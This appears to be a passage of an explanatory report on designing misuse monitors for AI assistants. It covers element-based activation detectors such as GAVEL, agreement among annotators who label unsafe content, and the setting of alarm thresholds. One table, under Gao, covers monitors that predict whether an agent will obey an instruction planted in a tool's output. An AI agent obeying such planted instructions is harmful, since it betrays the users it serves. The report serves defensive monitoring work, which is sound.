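Rules join the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule requires "Create Content" and at least one of "Click/Enter", "Provide/Give" and "Personal Information". The racism rule requires "Create Content", "Ethnoracial Identity" and either "Threaten" or "Spreading Hate Speech". "Threaten" appears in three of the nine rules, and a company could use it in a fourth without changing the detector.

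Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the detector on 300 short texts per element, which GPT-4.1 wrote and the monitored model then revised as described earlier. Each text illustrates a single element, so companies can add or share elements one at a time. The detector gives each element a probability. Real conversations mix elements, and the detector found more than one on the same token in 54% of the test dialogues.

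A rule can also give a graded score. When the rule requires all of its elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, which keeps one strong element from making up for a missing one. For example, if "Threaten" has a probability of 0.9 and "Taxation" 0.1, the score for a tax scam is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.

Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that very narrow elements make rules unwieldy and very broad ones bring back false alarms. They advise starting from one concrete misuse, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than an umbrella category such as "all phone scams". The next steps are to name the few activities and topics that make up the misuse and combine them in a rule.

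The debt collector could start with a case in which an assistant frightens a customer into paying by announcing a report that nobody intends to make. The elements might be "says that the company will report the customer", "names a public authority" and "sets a deadline". Annotators can check all three in the text and leave the reviewer to ask the company whether anyone intends to make the report.

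### Did the small elements help?

The main evidence that they did is a comparison with a classifier trained to recognize the nine misuse categories directly from activations. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false positive rate near 0, compared with 0.97 and 0.07 for the classifier. The harmless conversations in this test were the lookalikes mentioned earlier, which for racism included questions about the history of particular ethnic groups.

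The per-category classifier's results varied widely between categories, which the averages don't show. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections, and these two categories account for three quarters of its average false positive rate. On tax, romance and shopping scams, it did at least as well as GAVEL on both AUROC and false positives. A whole misuse category can apparently be a good enough concept when its cases resemble each other, as tax scams do.

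The two methods also used different training data, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of concept size. The per-category classifier learned from 9,000 malicious dialogues fed to the model unchanged, while GAVEL learned from text that the model had been prompted to revise while focusing on an element. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that this prompting made elements much easier to detect, so it may explain part of GAVEL's lead. However, the per-category classifier raised fewer false alarms than GAVEL on ordinary conversations.

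The test was also easy in some respects. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the two may share stylistic habits that real scammers don't have. Rozenfeld and colleagues also chose the nine scenarios and wrote the rules for them. This is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it doesn't show how well the rules would catch misuse that their writers hadn't thought of.

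They ran a partial outside test using three existing safety benchmarks. An automated tool wrote new elements and rules for each, and these caught between 76% of cases (phishing advice) and 98% (homophobia). But a detector that flagged everything would catch 100%, so these figures are hard to interpret without false positive rates, which they don't give for this test.

Some of GAVEL's rules are broader than their names. The election rule is meant to catch propaganda, but it requires only "Create Content" and "Electoral Politics". A student's request for a neutral article on how primaries work meets both conditions. When GPT-4 judged the test conversations using the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, it flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. It flagged none when it judged them without the definitions. GAVEL flagged only 1% or 2%. Its "Create Content" detector may respond to something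 narrower than the written definition, in which case the low false alarm rate is partly luck and the rule could behave differently on other text.

Splitting a misuse into elements doesn't remove every judgement either. Rozenfeld and colleagues criticize detectors trained on hate speech datasets for flagging harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, yet "Spreading Hate Speech" is one of their own elements. They define it as abusive, hostile or demeaning language against people, so annotators still have to decide what is demeaning. In the racism rule, mainly this element and "Threaten" separate racism from harmless text, since "Create Content" and "Ethnoracial Identity" also fit a school essay on immigration. "Sycophantic" similarly depends on what counts as excessive agreement. The rules do narrow the question, because a reviewer can see which element triggered an alarm and dispute it.

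### Other languages and models

The elements carried over well to other languages. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the detector on English texts and tested four randomly chosen misuse categories in Spanish and Mandarin. It caught 95% to 97% of cases in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of 2% or less. In English it caught 86% to 100%. The tax-scam rule did better in Spanish (97%) and Mandarin (98%) than in English (86%), which suggests that the test conversations differed in difficulty. So a company might be able to write its training texts in one language, but it would still have to check whether annotators in each country use "threat" the same way.

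The same texts and rules also worked on four small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 4B. Each model needs its own detector because its activations are different, but a company can keep the same vocabulary when it changes models. The study did not test the much larger models that companies now deploy.

### Whether reviewers notice the wrong level

If a monitor explains an alert with a concept that is too broad, a reviewer might think the concept is a mistake, or might not notice that it is too broad. Müller studied a similar case with 33 participants and a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each decision, participants saw the picture and a "concept", a set of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognized. They rated how well the AI performed from 0 to 100.

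The average rating was 62.8 when all five snippets showed the same action as the picture, such as walking on the tracks. It fell to 54.8 when the snippets showed people doing various things on the tracks, which made the concept more general, and to 56.6 when they all showed the same wrong action, such as standing on the tracks. Müller had expected people to prefer the general concept to the wrong one, but the difference was not significant. Ratings fell much further, to 39.9, when the snippets showed people in the wrong position relative to the tracks.

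People noticed errors in the feature that made the scene dangerous, but they didn't distinguish a general concept from a wrong one when the error concerned a detail. This failure is less alarming because walking and standing on the tracks are about equally dangerous. Participants also had to work out the general concept from five pictures, and a written label such as "person on the tracks" would have made it obvious. For monitoring, this is a reason to state the general concept in words as well as show a reviewer similar past cases.

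A monitor could also show two levels of detail at once. Xie and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model for images that uses broad features, such as having four legs, to recognize a dog, and narrower ones to recognize its breed. They left out "animal" because its typical features, such as being alive, are hard to see in a picture. Similarly, "harmful" is a poor starting point for a text detector because its typical features are hard to identify in text.

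Fifty people rated the explanations for 35 images on a five-point scale. Explanations with two levels of detail scored 3.39 for helpfulness, compared with 2.85 for an earlier model's one-level explanations. The raters only gave their opinions, so we don't know whether the two-level explanations would have helped them catch more of the model's errors.

The new model was also more accurate on ImageNet, a standard image collection, scoring 75.5% compared with 72.0% for the earlier model. Giving the earlier model as many concepts raised its accuracy only to 72.1%, so the number of concepts doesn't explain the gain. But the new model also scored only 72.0% when Xie and colleagues trained its two levels without encouraging them to agree. The gain therefore seems to come from making the levels consistent, and adding a broad label above a narrow one may achieve little by itself. Even with that training,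 the narrow label didn't belong under the broad one for about 16% of the images. A company using such a model would need to decide how reviewers should handle alerts with conflicting labels, such as "ordinary payment reminder: tax-authority scam".

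## Measuring whether people apply a word the same way

Before training a detector on a label, a company can test whether people apply the label the same way. It writes a definition, has several annotators label the same cases separately, and measures how much they agree. It then looks for the causes of disagreement, revises the definition, and repeats the test. Perfect agreement is unlikely, because people differ even over everyday nouns. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests that two rounds are usually enough.

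Each round needs new cases, because annotators who have just argued over a message will probably agree on it afterwards, regardless of the definition. New annotators also help. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), researchers used recurring disagreements to decide which categories to merge, rename or redefine. Three people who had not helped develop the categories then applied the final version.

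The debt collector's first definition might be "the assistant threatens the customer", which leaves open what counts as a threat. A second version could be "The assistant says that the company will do something the customer would not want, such as reporting them to an authority, unless they pay. This includes lawful consequences but not threats that the customer quotes." *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, draws a similar contrast between a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" and a ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups. The model's developers also had software label the same content under two slightly different wordings of a policy, and concentrated on the cases where the labels differed. The debt collector could do the same to find messages that its definition leaves unclear.

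### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label 100 of the assistant's responses.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A passes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 responses, which sounds good. But each of them flags 20% of the responses. If they did so at random, both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree 68% of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieve:

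kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The corpus guidelines accept 0.6 but recommend at least 0.8. These cut-offs are conventions, and kappa also depends on how common the label is. If each annotator had flagged half of the responses and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6.

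Rare labels can therefore have high raw agreement and a low kappa. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets for each of the labels "scam" and "adult content", but kappa (in Fleiss's version, for more than two annotators) averaged 0.25 for scam and 0.71 for adult content. The 0.25 reflects real disagreement and is not just a side effect of rarity. Suppose two annotators each flag 20 of 1,000 tweets and have only five in common. They agree on 97% of the tweets and kappa is 0.23, but each leaves unflagged three quarters of the tweets the other flags. For a rare label, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's flags that the other confirms, which is what a company building a detector needs to know.

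Small tests are also imprecise. With 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval around our kappa of 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, so a rise of 0.1 after a revision may be due to chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some of them skip cases, and on a five-point scale it can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It also calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rate of flagging. This difference barely matters for our pair, whose alpha is 0.378. But if one annotator flags 10 responses and the other flags those 10 and 30 more, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.20, because kappa partly adjusts for one annotator being stricter than the other.

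### Does a better definition help?

A written definition can help a great deal if it is detailed enough. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their kappa was 0.20. The second group received a short definition of hate speech and did no better, at 0.15. The third group received the definition and detailed guidelines, and their kappa was 0.78. Chance agreement was about 70% in every group, so the gain doesn't come from a change in how many posts people flagged. The first two groups also disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that people with a short definition still went by their own opinion.

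That experiment compared different people, but several projects have measured agreement before and after revising their guidelines, with mixed results. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories of psychological defence. They met after each round to review disagreements and update the guidelines. Kappa fell from 0.496 to 0.426, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. It was 0.639 in the main annotation, although by then the annotators also saw a software tool's suggestions, which may have made their answers more similar.

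*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave something unsaid. Agreement among three annotators, measured by alpha, rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over the first three sets, most sharply after the guidelines restricted what the unsaid part could be about, then fell to 0.310 in the fourth. The researchers blamed one annotator, whose work got worse towards the end of each set. But this annotator and one of the others had a kappa of 0.746 in the fourth set, so it isn't always obvious who is making the mistakes.

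In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts checked health claims from Reddit against published research. Agreement stayed low even after the researchers clarified the labels, though they tested this on only five claims. The researchers then changed the task by dropping claims that clinical trials could not settle and telling the experts which patients, treatments and outcomes to consider.

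Threats may be among the harder cases to label consistently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed mostly over rude, intolerant or threatening content. They disagreed on 31 posts from a random sample and settled 21 of these by discussion. The discussion also improved the guidelines, but the annotators still disagreed on 283 posts when they applied the improved guidelines to two sets with more objectionable material.

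Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and themselves as expert coders. When they clarified a codebook that had left too much open, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, also found that a panel of models judged 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations more consistently after the researchers' system rewrote ambiguous rules. Giving the models instructions on how to interpret the rules, like those that guide judges, also made their judgments more consistent.

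A definition can produce high agreement and still be a poor one. Nakamura and colleagues point out that anyone can count a keyword reliably, but that the count may be a poor measure of the concept.

### Descriptions, verdicts and rankings

Agreement also depends on what annotators have to judge. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts on disability, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg, and collected 525 responses from three language models. Four annotators with experience of disability rated every prompt, and two of them judged whether each response was harmful.

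| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which type of disability does the prompt concern? | alpha 0.858 |
| How harmful is the prompt, from 1 to 5? | alpha 0.632 |
| How severe is the harm, on three separate scales? | alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Is the response harmful? | kappa 0.31 on average |

The two annotators disagreed on 143 responses, or 27.2%, and agreed that about 67 were harmful. So they agreed on fewer than a third of the about 210 responses that at least one of them called harmful.

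The descriptive question had the highest agreement (0.858), but it was also the easiest. Each prompt targeted one area of disability, and some stated it outright ("I'm blind"). People therefore agree on a description when the answer is in the text, but they might agree less when it requires more inference. The gap between 0.632 and 0.31 is harder to interpret, because one is an alpha for a five-point scale and the other is a kappa for a yes-or-no question.

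The verdict "harmful" also covered very different things. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Each of these two figures comes from only 10 or 11 prompts and about 30 responses. Kim, Tanase and Mallon believe that disabled people genuinely disagree about pity and erasure. They argue that vague guidelines can't be the reason, since the same guidelines led to agreement on physical harm, but guidelines can be clear about physical harm and still be vague about pity.

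The annotators agreed much more on rankings. Their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This fits Barsalou's finding that people can share a ranking without agreeing where a category ends. But the 0.99 compares averages over at least ten prompts per category, and averages hide disagreement about individual cases, as they did in Rosch's ratings. For example, the annotators rated the erasure prompts among the most harmful, at 4.55 out of 5 on average, but hardly agreed on which responses to them did harm. A company could use such a ranking to decide which problem to work on first, but not which messages to flag.

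### When the annotators are experts

Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will agree in their ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (January 2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, after 90 minutes of practice with the eight five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they count anything below 0.40 as poor. The correlation also falls when all the responses are about equally good, which may partly explain the low values, because ratings typically differed from their average by only about half a point.

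Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clear a response is about the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on this scale, explaining that a response earned a high mark only if it said it came from an AI and not a professional. Another gave marks from 3 to 5 and was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. But a difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is about −1, even though they never rank two responses differently.

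Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists' values conflict in a way that practice and discussion cannot resolve. The psychiatrists do seem to want different things from an AI, but a company could replace "boundaries" with two descriptive labels, "says that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help". The psychiatrists would probably agree on which responses fit each label, and the company could then decide which of these behaviors to require.

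The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about responses on ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was small, at 0.137 of a point, but it is evidence against the idea that experts will agree more when lives are at stake. The results for the two harm scales are confusing because the paper describes 5 as the best mark on every scale, yet interprets one psychiatrist's high marks on these two as meaning more harm. If 5 did mean best, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries was also the least worried about harm.

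### Communities and cultures

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the majority's in 34% of cases. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority labelled them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A detector trained on the majority's labels would therefore learn to label as safe many conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

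Ratings also depend on whether the rater belongs to the group a message is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) had three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rate each of 6,822 posts about groups such as women, Muslims and Asian people. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of this is noise, since alpha was only 0.30 to 0.47 and two random sets of three people would also have disagreed fairly often. But outsiders more often saw harm that members did not in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people, so no single correction to the outsiders' ratings would fix both.

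Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for cultural differences in safety ratings. They found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their countries. In six of them, a rater's cultural region helped to predict safety ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age and gender. Region explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, so people from the same region still differ a lot. They also sorted countries into four groups by how people there answered surveys about values. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items would probably be rated unsafe by only one group, though a stricter test reduced this to about 3%. All five raters from one group marked one such item, an angry comment about the Catholic Church, as offensive, while none of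 the eight raters from another group did.

### Three causes of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of disagreement into mistakes, ambiguous wording and differing values. If one of the debt collector's annotators flags a conversation in which the customer made the threat, that is a mistake, and better instructions or training should prevent it. If the definition leaves unclear whether warning of lawful consequences counts as a threat, the company has to reword it. If two annotators understand the rule but one thinks any pressure on debtors is wrong, more training won't help, and the company has to decide whose view its monitor will follow. In practice, ambiguity and values overlap, because the company can't clarify "threat" without deciding how much pressure it considers acceptable.

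Annotators can explain some of their ratings themselves. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read 5,372 comments that people left while judging AI-generated images. Many of the comments gave reasons outside the official categories, such as scary distorted faces. Annotators also tended to rate images as more harmful to others than to themselves, so a definition of "harmful" should specify who is harmed. But only 16.8% of the ratings came with a comment, and a third of the annotators never left one. People also can't always report the real reasons for their decisions.

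Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer the reasons from the labels. They take three steps to build an Annotator Policy Model, a simple set of rules that imitates one annotator.

1. They had GPT-4o go through a safety dataset and list words and phrases relevant to safety. After merging similar ones, they had 483 descriptive concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. It doesn't judge whether they are harmful.
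3. For each annotator, they fit a simple model that predicts "unsafe" from these concepts. One version adds up a weight for each concept. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or C". Both predict "safe" unless the concepts give a reason not to.

Because every model uses the same concepts, the researchers can compare two annotators by finding the rules that only one of them follows. As a test, they told GPT-4o to label texts in the role of "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and then of "Bob", who considers drugs safe. As expected, the rules that only Alice followed were all about drugs, and those that only Bob followed were all about weapons.

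When they applied the method to the DICES data, they found that some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user said, even if the chatbot replied safely. They count this as a mistake, since the task was to judge the reply. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't make clear whether such replies were acceptable, so these were cases of ambiguity. Judgments also differed between groups, with millennials more likely than older annotators to call it unsafe when the chatbot answered a flat-earth believer kindly and moved on to Mount Everest.

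### How far to trust the inferred rules

The paper's summary reports that the models' accuracy is above 80%, but the detailed results for the five language-model annotators range from 71% to 83%. Accuracy can also be high when most texts are safe, even if a model misses many of the unsafe ones. The second version of the model caught between 47% and 78% of the texts that these annotators called unsafe.

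These errors matter because they are at least as common as the disagreements the imitations are meant to explain. Any two of the five language models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of texts. If the imitation of each annotator is wrong about 17 to 29% of the time, a rule that appears in only one imitation may be a mistake in that imitation. The test with Alice and Bob doesn't rule this out, because their policies differed far more than those of most real annotators. In a further check, the researchers edited texts to remove whatever had triggered a rule, and the annotator's own verdict usually changed as the rule predicted.

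Another weakness is that a language model proposed the concepts and software assigned them, so there is no evidence that people would agree on when they apply. The DICES results may also include careless labels, because Oesterling and colleagues report using labels from all 123 raters, including the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues excluded.

They also acknowledge that the method shows what annotators disagree about, but not why. An annotator who marks the whole conversation as unsafe may have misread the task, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with someone who is being hateful. The rule would be the same either way. The company can narrow down the cause by having annotators label some messages a second time. Those who contradict themselves are probably careless or unsure. If annotators are consistent, the company can clarify the definition and test again, and any disagreement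 that remains is more likely to be about values.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many teams settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well when the disagreements come from mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. But suppose 30% of people firmly believe the tax-office message is a threat. A majority of three random annotators will label it a threat 22% of the time, and a majority of a hundred almost never will. Adding votes makes the label more stable but leaves out the minority's view.

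Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging their psychiatrists' ratings because the result would be a compromise that none of the psychiatrists holds. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start, that researchers keep the ratings separate, and that a person review cases with strong disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a detector flags whatever any group considers unsafe. But the extra rules can only add alarms, and Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders often see harm where the people concerned do not. Flagging everything that anyone objects to could therefore silence some of the people it is supposed to protect.

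How disputed responses are settled can change the results considerably. In DisaBench, a fifth person settled the 143 disputed responses and called 57 of them harmful, making the overall harm rate 23.6%. This person had no lived experience of disability and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. If every disputed response counted as safe, the rate would be about 13%, and if every one counted as harmful, it would be 40%.

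Röttger and colleagues argue that a team should decide in advance whether it wants to record opinions or apply one rule. They call the first approach "descriptive" annotation, which is unrelated to descriptive labels. A low kappa means only that opinions differ if the team is collecting opinions, but if annotators are supposed to apply a rule, it means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. A company that runs a monitor needs a rule, because the monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't. But the company would benefit from collecting opinions, including those of customers, before writing the rule.

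A company may be able to use language models to find the difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with expert coders about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and that models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided people. A company could have several models label everything and send people the texts on which the models disagree. Models are less useful for predicting what people elsewhere would think. The small models that Saakyan and colleagues tested could not reliably predict the verdicts of their four cultural groups, although they helped somewhat in finding the items on which the groups would differ.

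Whatever rule the company adopts, it should store each annotator's label, not just the majority label. If six of ten annotators call one message a threat and all ten call another a threat, a majority vote gives both messages the same label. With the individual labels, the company can still treat the two messages differently.

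## Setting an alarm threshold for a graded concept

If the company stores every annotator's label, it knows that six in ten annotators called a message a threat. Its monitor still has to either raise an alarm or not, and the definition of "threat" doesn't specify how many annotators are enough. The company has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm missed threats and false alarms would each do.

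OpenAI had to set a threshold for "imminent and credible risk", its standard for telling the police about a user. In June 2025 it banned an account belonging to the person later accused of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Global News, OpenAI didn't contact the police before the shooting because it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had made its criteria more flexible, because users might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence, and that it would refer the same account to the police today. OpenAI kept the wording of the standard but now applies it to more cases.

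A looser standard also causes more false alarms. Michael Geist's blog (2026) warns that holding chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations to the police creates risks. A company may also weigh drawbacks unrelated to safety. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegation.

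### Weighing the costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that a decision should have the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a message is a threat, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is cheaper when

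p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this to two ways of using the debt collector's detector, with invented costs.

| | Alarm goes to a reviewer | Alarm shuts down the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $5 | $380 |
| Cost of a miss | $95 | $95 |
| Threshold | 5/100 = 0.05 | 380/475 = 0.80 |

A message with a 0.3 probability of being a threat should therefore go to a reviewer, because sending it costs $3.50 on average (0.7 × $5) and not sending it costs $28.50 (0.3 × $95). Under the same definition of a threat, the message should not trigger a shutdown of the assistant, because shutting it down would cost $266 on average.

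Costs can also differ from message to message. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) allows each case its own threshold, which is one way to account for degrees of membership. If missing a violent threat costs $495, the reviewer should see anything above 0.01, but the threshold rises to 0.20 if missing mild pressure costs $20.

People who know all the facts may still disagree about a borderline message, so it isn't obvious what p is the probability of. The company can avoid this problem by asking a question with a definite answer, such as whether the customer who receives the message would feel threatened. If 30% of customers would, p is 0.3. The company can estimate p by asking annotators who resemble its customers.

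### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, and many detectors' scores are not. In a calibrated detector, for example, 30% of the messages scored 0.3 are threats. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that with a single fixed threshold, the scores need to be calibrated only at that point, since any other score is either above or below it. A company that expects its costs to change needs calibration across the whole range. A company can also skip the formula, try many thresholds on labelled conversations and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

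Training data often contain a much higher share of threats than real traffic does. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a correction for this. If the training data had r threats for each innocent message and real traffic has r′, the threshold should be r / (r + r′) when a false alarm and a missed threat cost the same. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.999 for a detector trained on equal numbers of each and used where one message in 1,000 is a threat. With the debt collector's costs of $5 for a false alarm and $95 for a missed threat, the reviewer's threshold becomes about 0.98 on the detector's original scale. A team that left it at 0.05 would send reviewers far too many harmless messages.

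### Why most alarms are false

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the ordinary conversations from UltraChat (conversations with an AI assistant) and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum (everyday dialogues between people). Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations, one in 1,000 is misuse, and the monitor catches 95% of the misuse.

| | At UltraChat's rate | At DialogueSum's rate |
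|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms (of 99,900 innocent conversations) | 8,791 | 799 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Cost of the false alarms at $5 each | $43,955 | $3,995 |
| Losses prevented at $95 each | $9,025 | $9,025 |

The monitor would pay for itself only at the lower false positive rate. A company with an assistant will probably see a rate closer to the higher one, because UltraChat resembles its traffic more. Catching all 100 cases instead of 95 would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

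The lower rate is also uncertain. If each collection supplied half of the 1,000 test conversations, 0.8% means four false alarms in 500, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2%. The share of alarms that are real would then be between about 4% and 30%. Rozenfeld and colleagues set their thresholds using misuse conversations and 20 checked dialogues for each element, rather than ordinary traffic, which may partly explain the 8.8% rate.

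The same arithmetic applies to alarms that people raise. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for the more than 200 police referrals it made that quarter. Nobody outside the company can judge whether its threshold is too high or too low without knowing how many of the referred users were dangerous and how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

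Vague words make the problem worse, because borderline cases can outnumber clear ones. "Threat" has far more borderline cases than "names a public authority". For example, a debt collector's assistant sends many stern but lawful reminders. Suppose the 100,000 conversations include 2,000 of these reminders and 100 clear threats. A detector that catches 95 of the threats, flags half of the reminders and flags nothing else will raise 1,095 alarms, of which about 9% are clear threats. If the company counts stern reminders as threats, all of these alarms become correct, although the reviewers still read the same messages. So the share of correct alarms means little for a vague word until the company decides how to classify borderline cases.

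### From good scores to useful alarms

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether monitors with a high AUROC also work at a fixed threshold. Gao set each threshold on separate innocent cases, so that with 95% confidence no more than 5% or 10% of new innocent cases would trigger an alarm. The first two rows below are for monitors that read both a model's activations and the text, and the others are for monitors that read only activations.

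| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught with a 5% limit | Caught with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms. A detector can rank most pairs of cases correctly and still give its highest scores to a few innocent ones. The threshold then has to be above those scores to stay within the false-alarm limit, and the detector misses most real cases.

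The 0 of 38 is less surprising given how Gao measured performance. Gao ran each agent task ten times and calculated the 0.922 AUROC over single attempts, but counted alarms over whole tasks. Other monitors in the same test had an AUROC of only about 0.80 when scored by task. A cautious threshold also caused some of the misses. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 innocent cases for setting the threshold, so the 5% limit on false alarms required placing it at the highest innocent score. The monitor then raised false alarms on only 0.7% of new cases, well below the limit. With more innocent cases, Gao might have been able to set a lower threshold.

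The web agent test had no threshold because it had only 23 independent innocent cases. If a company sets its threshold at the highest of m innocent scores, the chance that more than 5% of all innocent cases lie above it is 0.95^m. It takes 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%. Limiting false alarms to 10% of innocent cases instead takes 29, and the 0.1% limit that our earlier example needed takes 2,995. The cases have to be independent, so 59 messages from one customer don't count as 59 cases. Innocent cases also measure only the false alarm rate, not how many threats the company will catch.

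New traffic may also differ from the cases used to set the threshold. In the planted-instruction test, two monitors with a 10% limit flagged 19% and 20% of the tasks with safe attempts. Gao calculated that a rate as high as the 19% would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the old and new cases came from the same source.

Repeated checks add false alarms. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of innocent messages will flag 40% of innocent conversations with ten messages and 64% of those with twenty. Errors within one conversation are probably correlated, which would make the true figures lower. A company should still measure false alarms per conversation if its reviewers have to read whole conversations.

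Activations can still be useful. Adding them to a simple text-based monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests it caught from 38% to 64% with a 5% limit on false alarms. Gao also tried training the refusal monitor to do well at low false alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10% limit the monitor caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version built for the 5% limit did much worse than the original, so the method is not yet dependable. All four tests used small models, and Gao didn't measure what reviewing an alarm costs.

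### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

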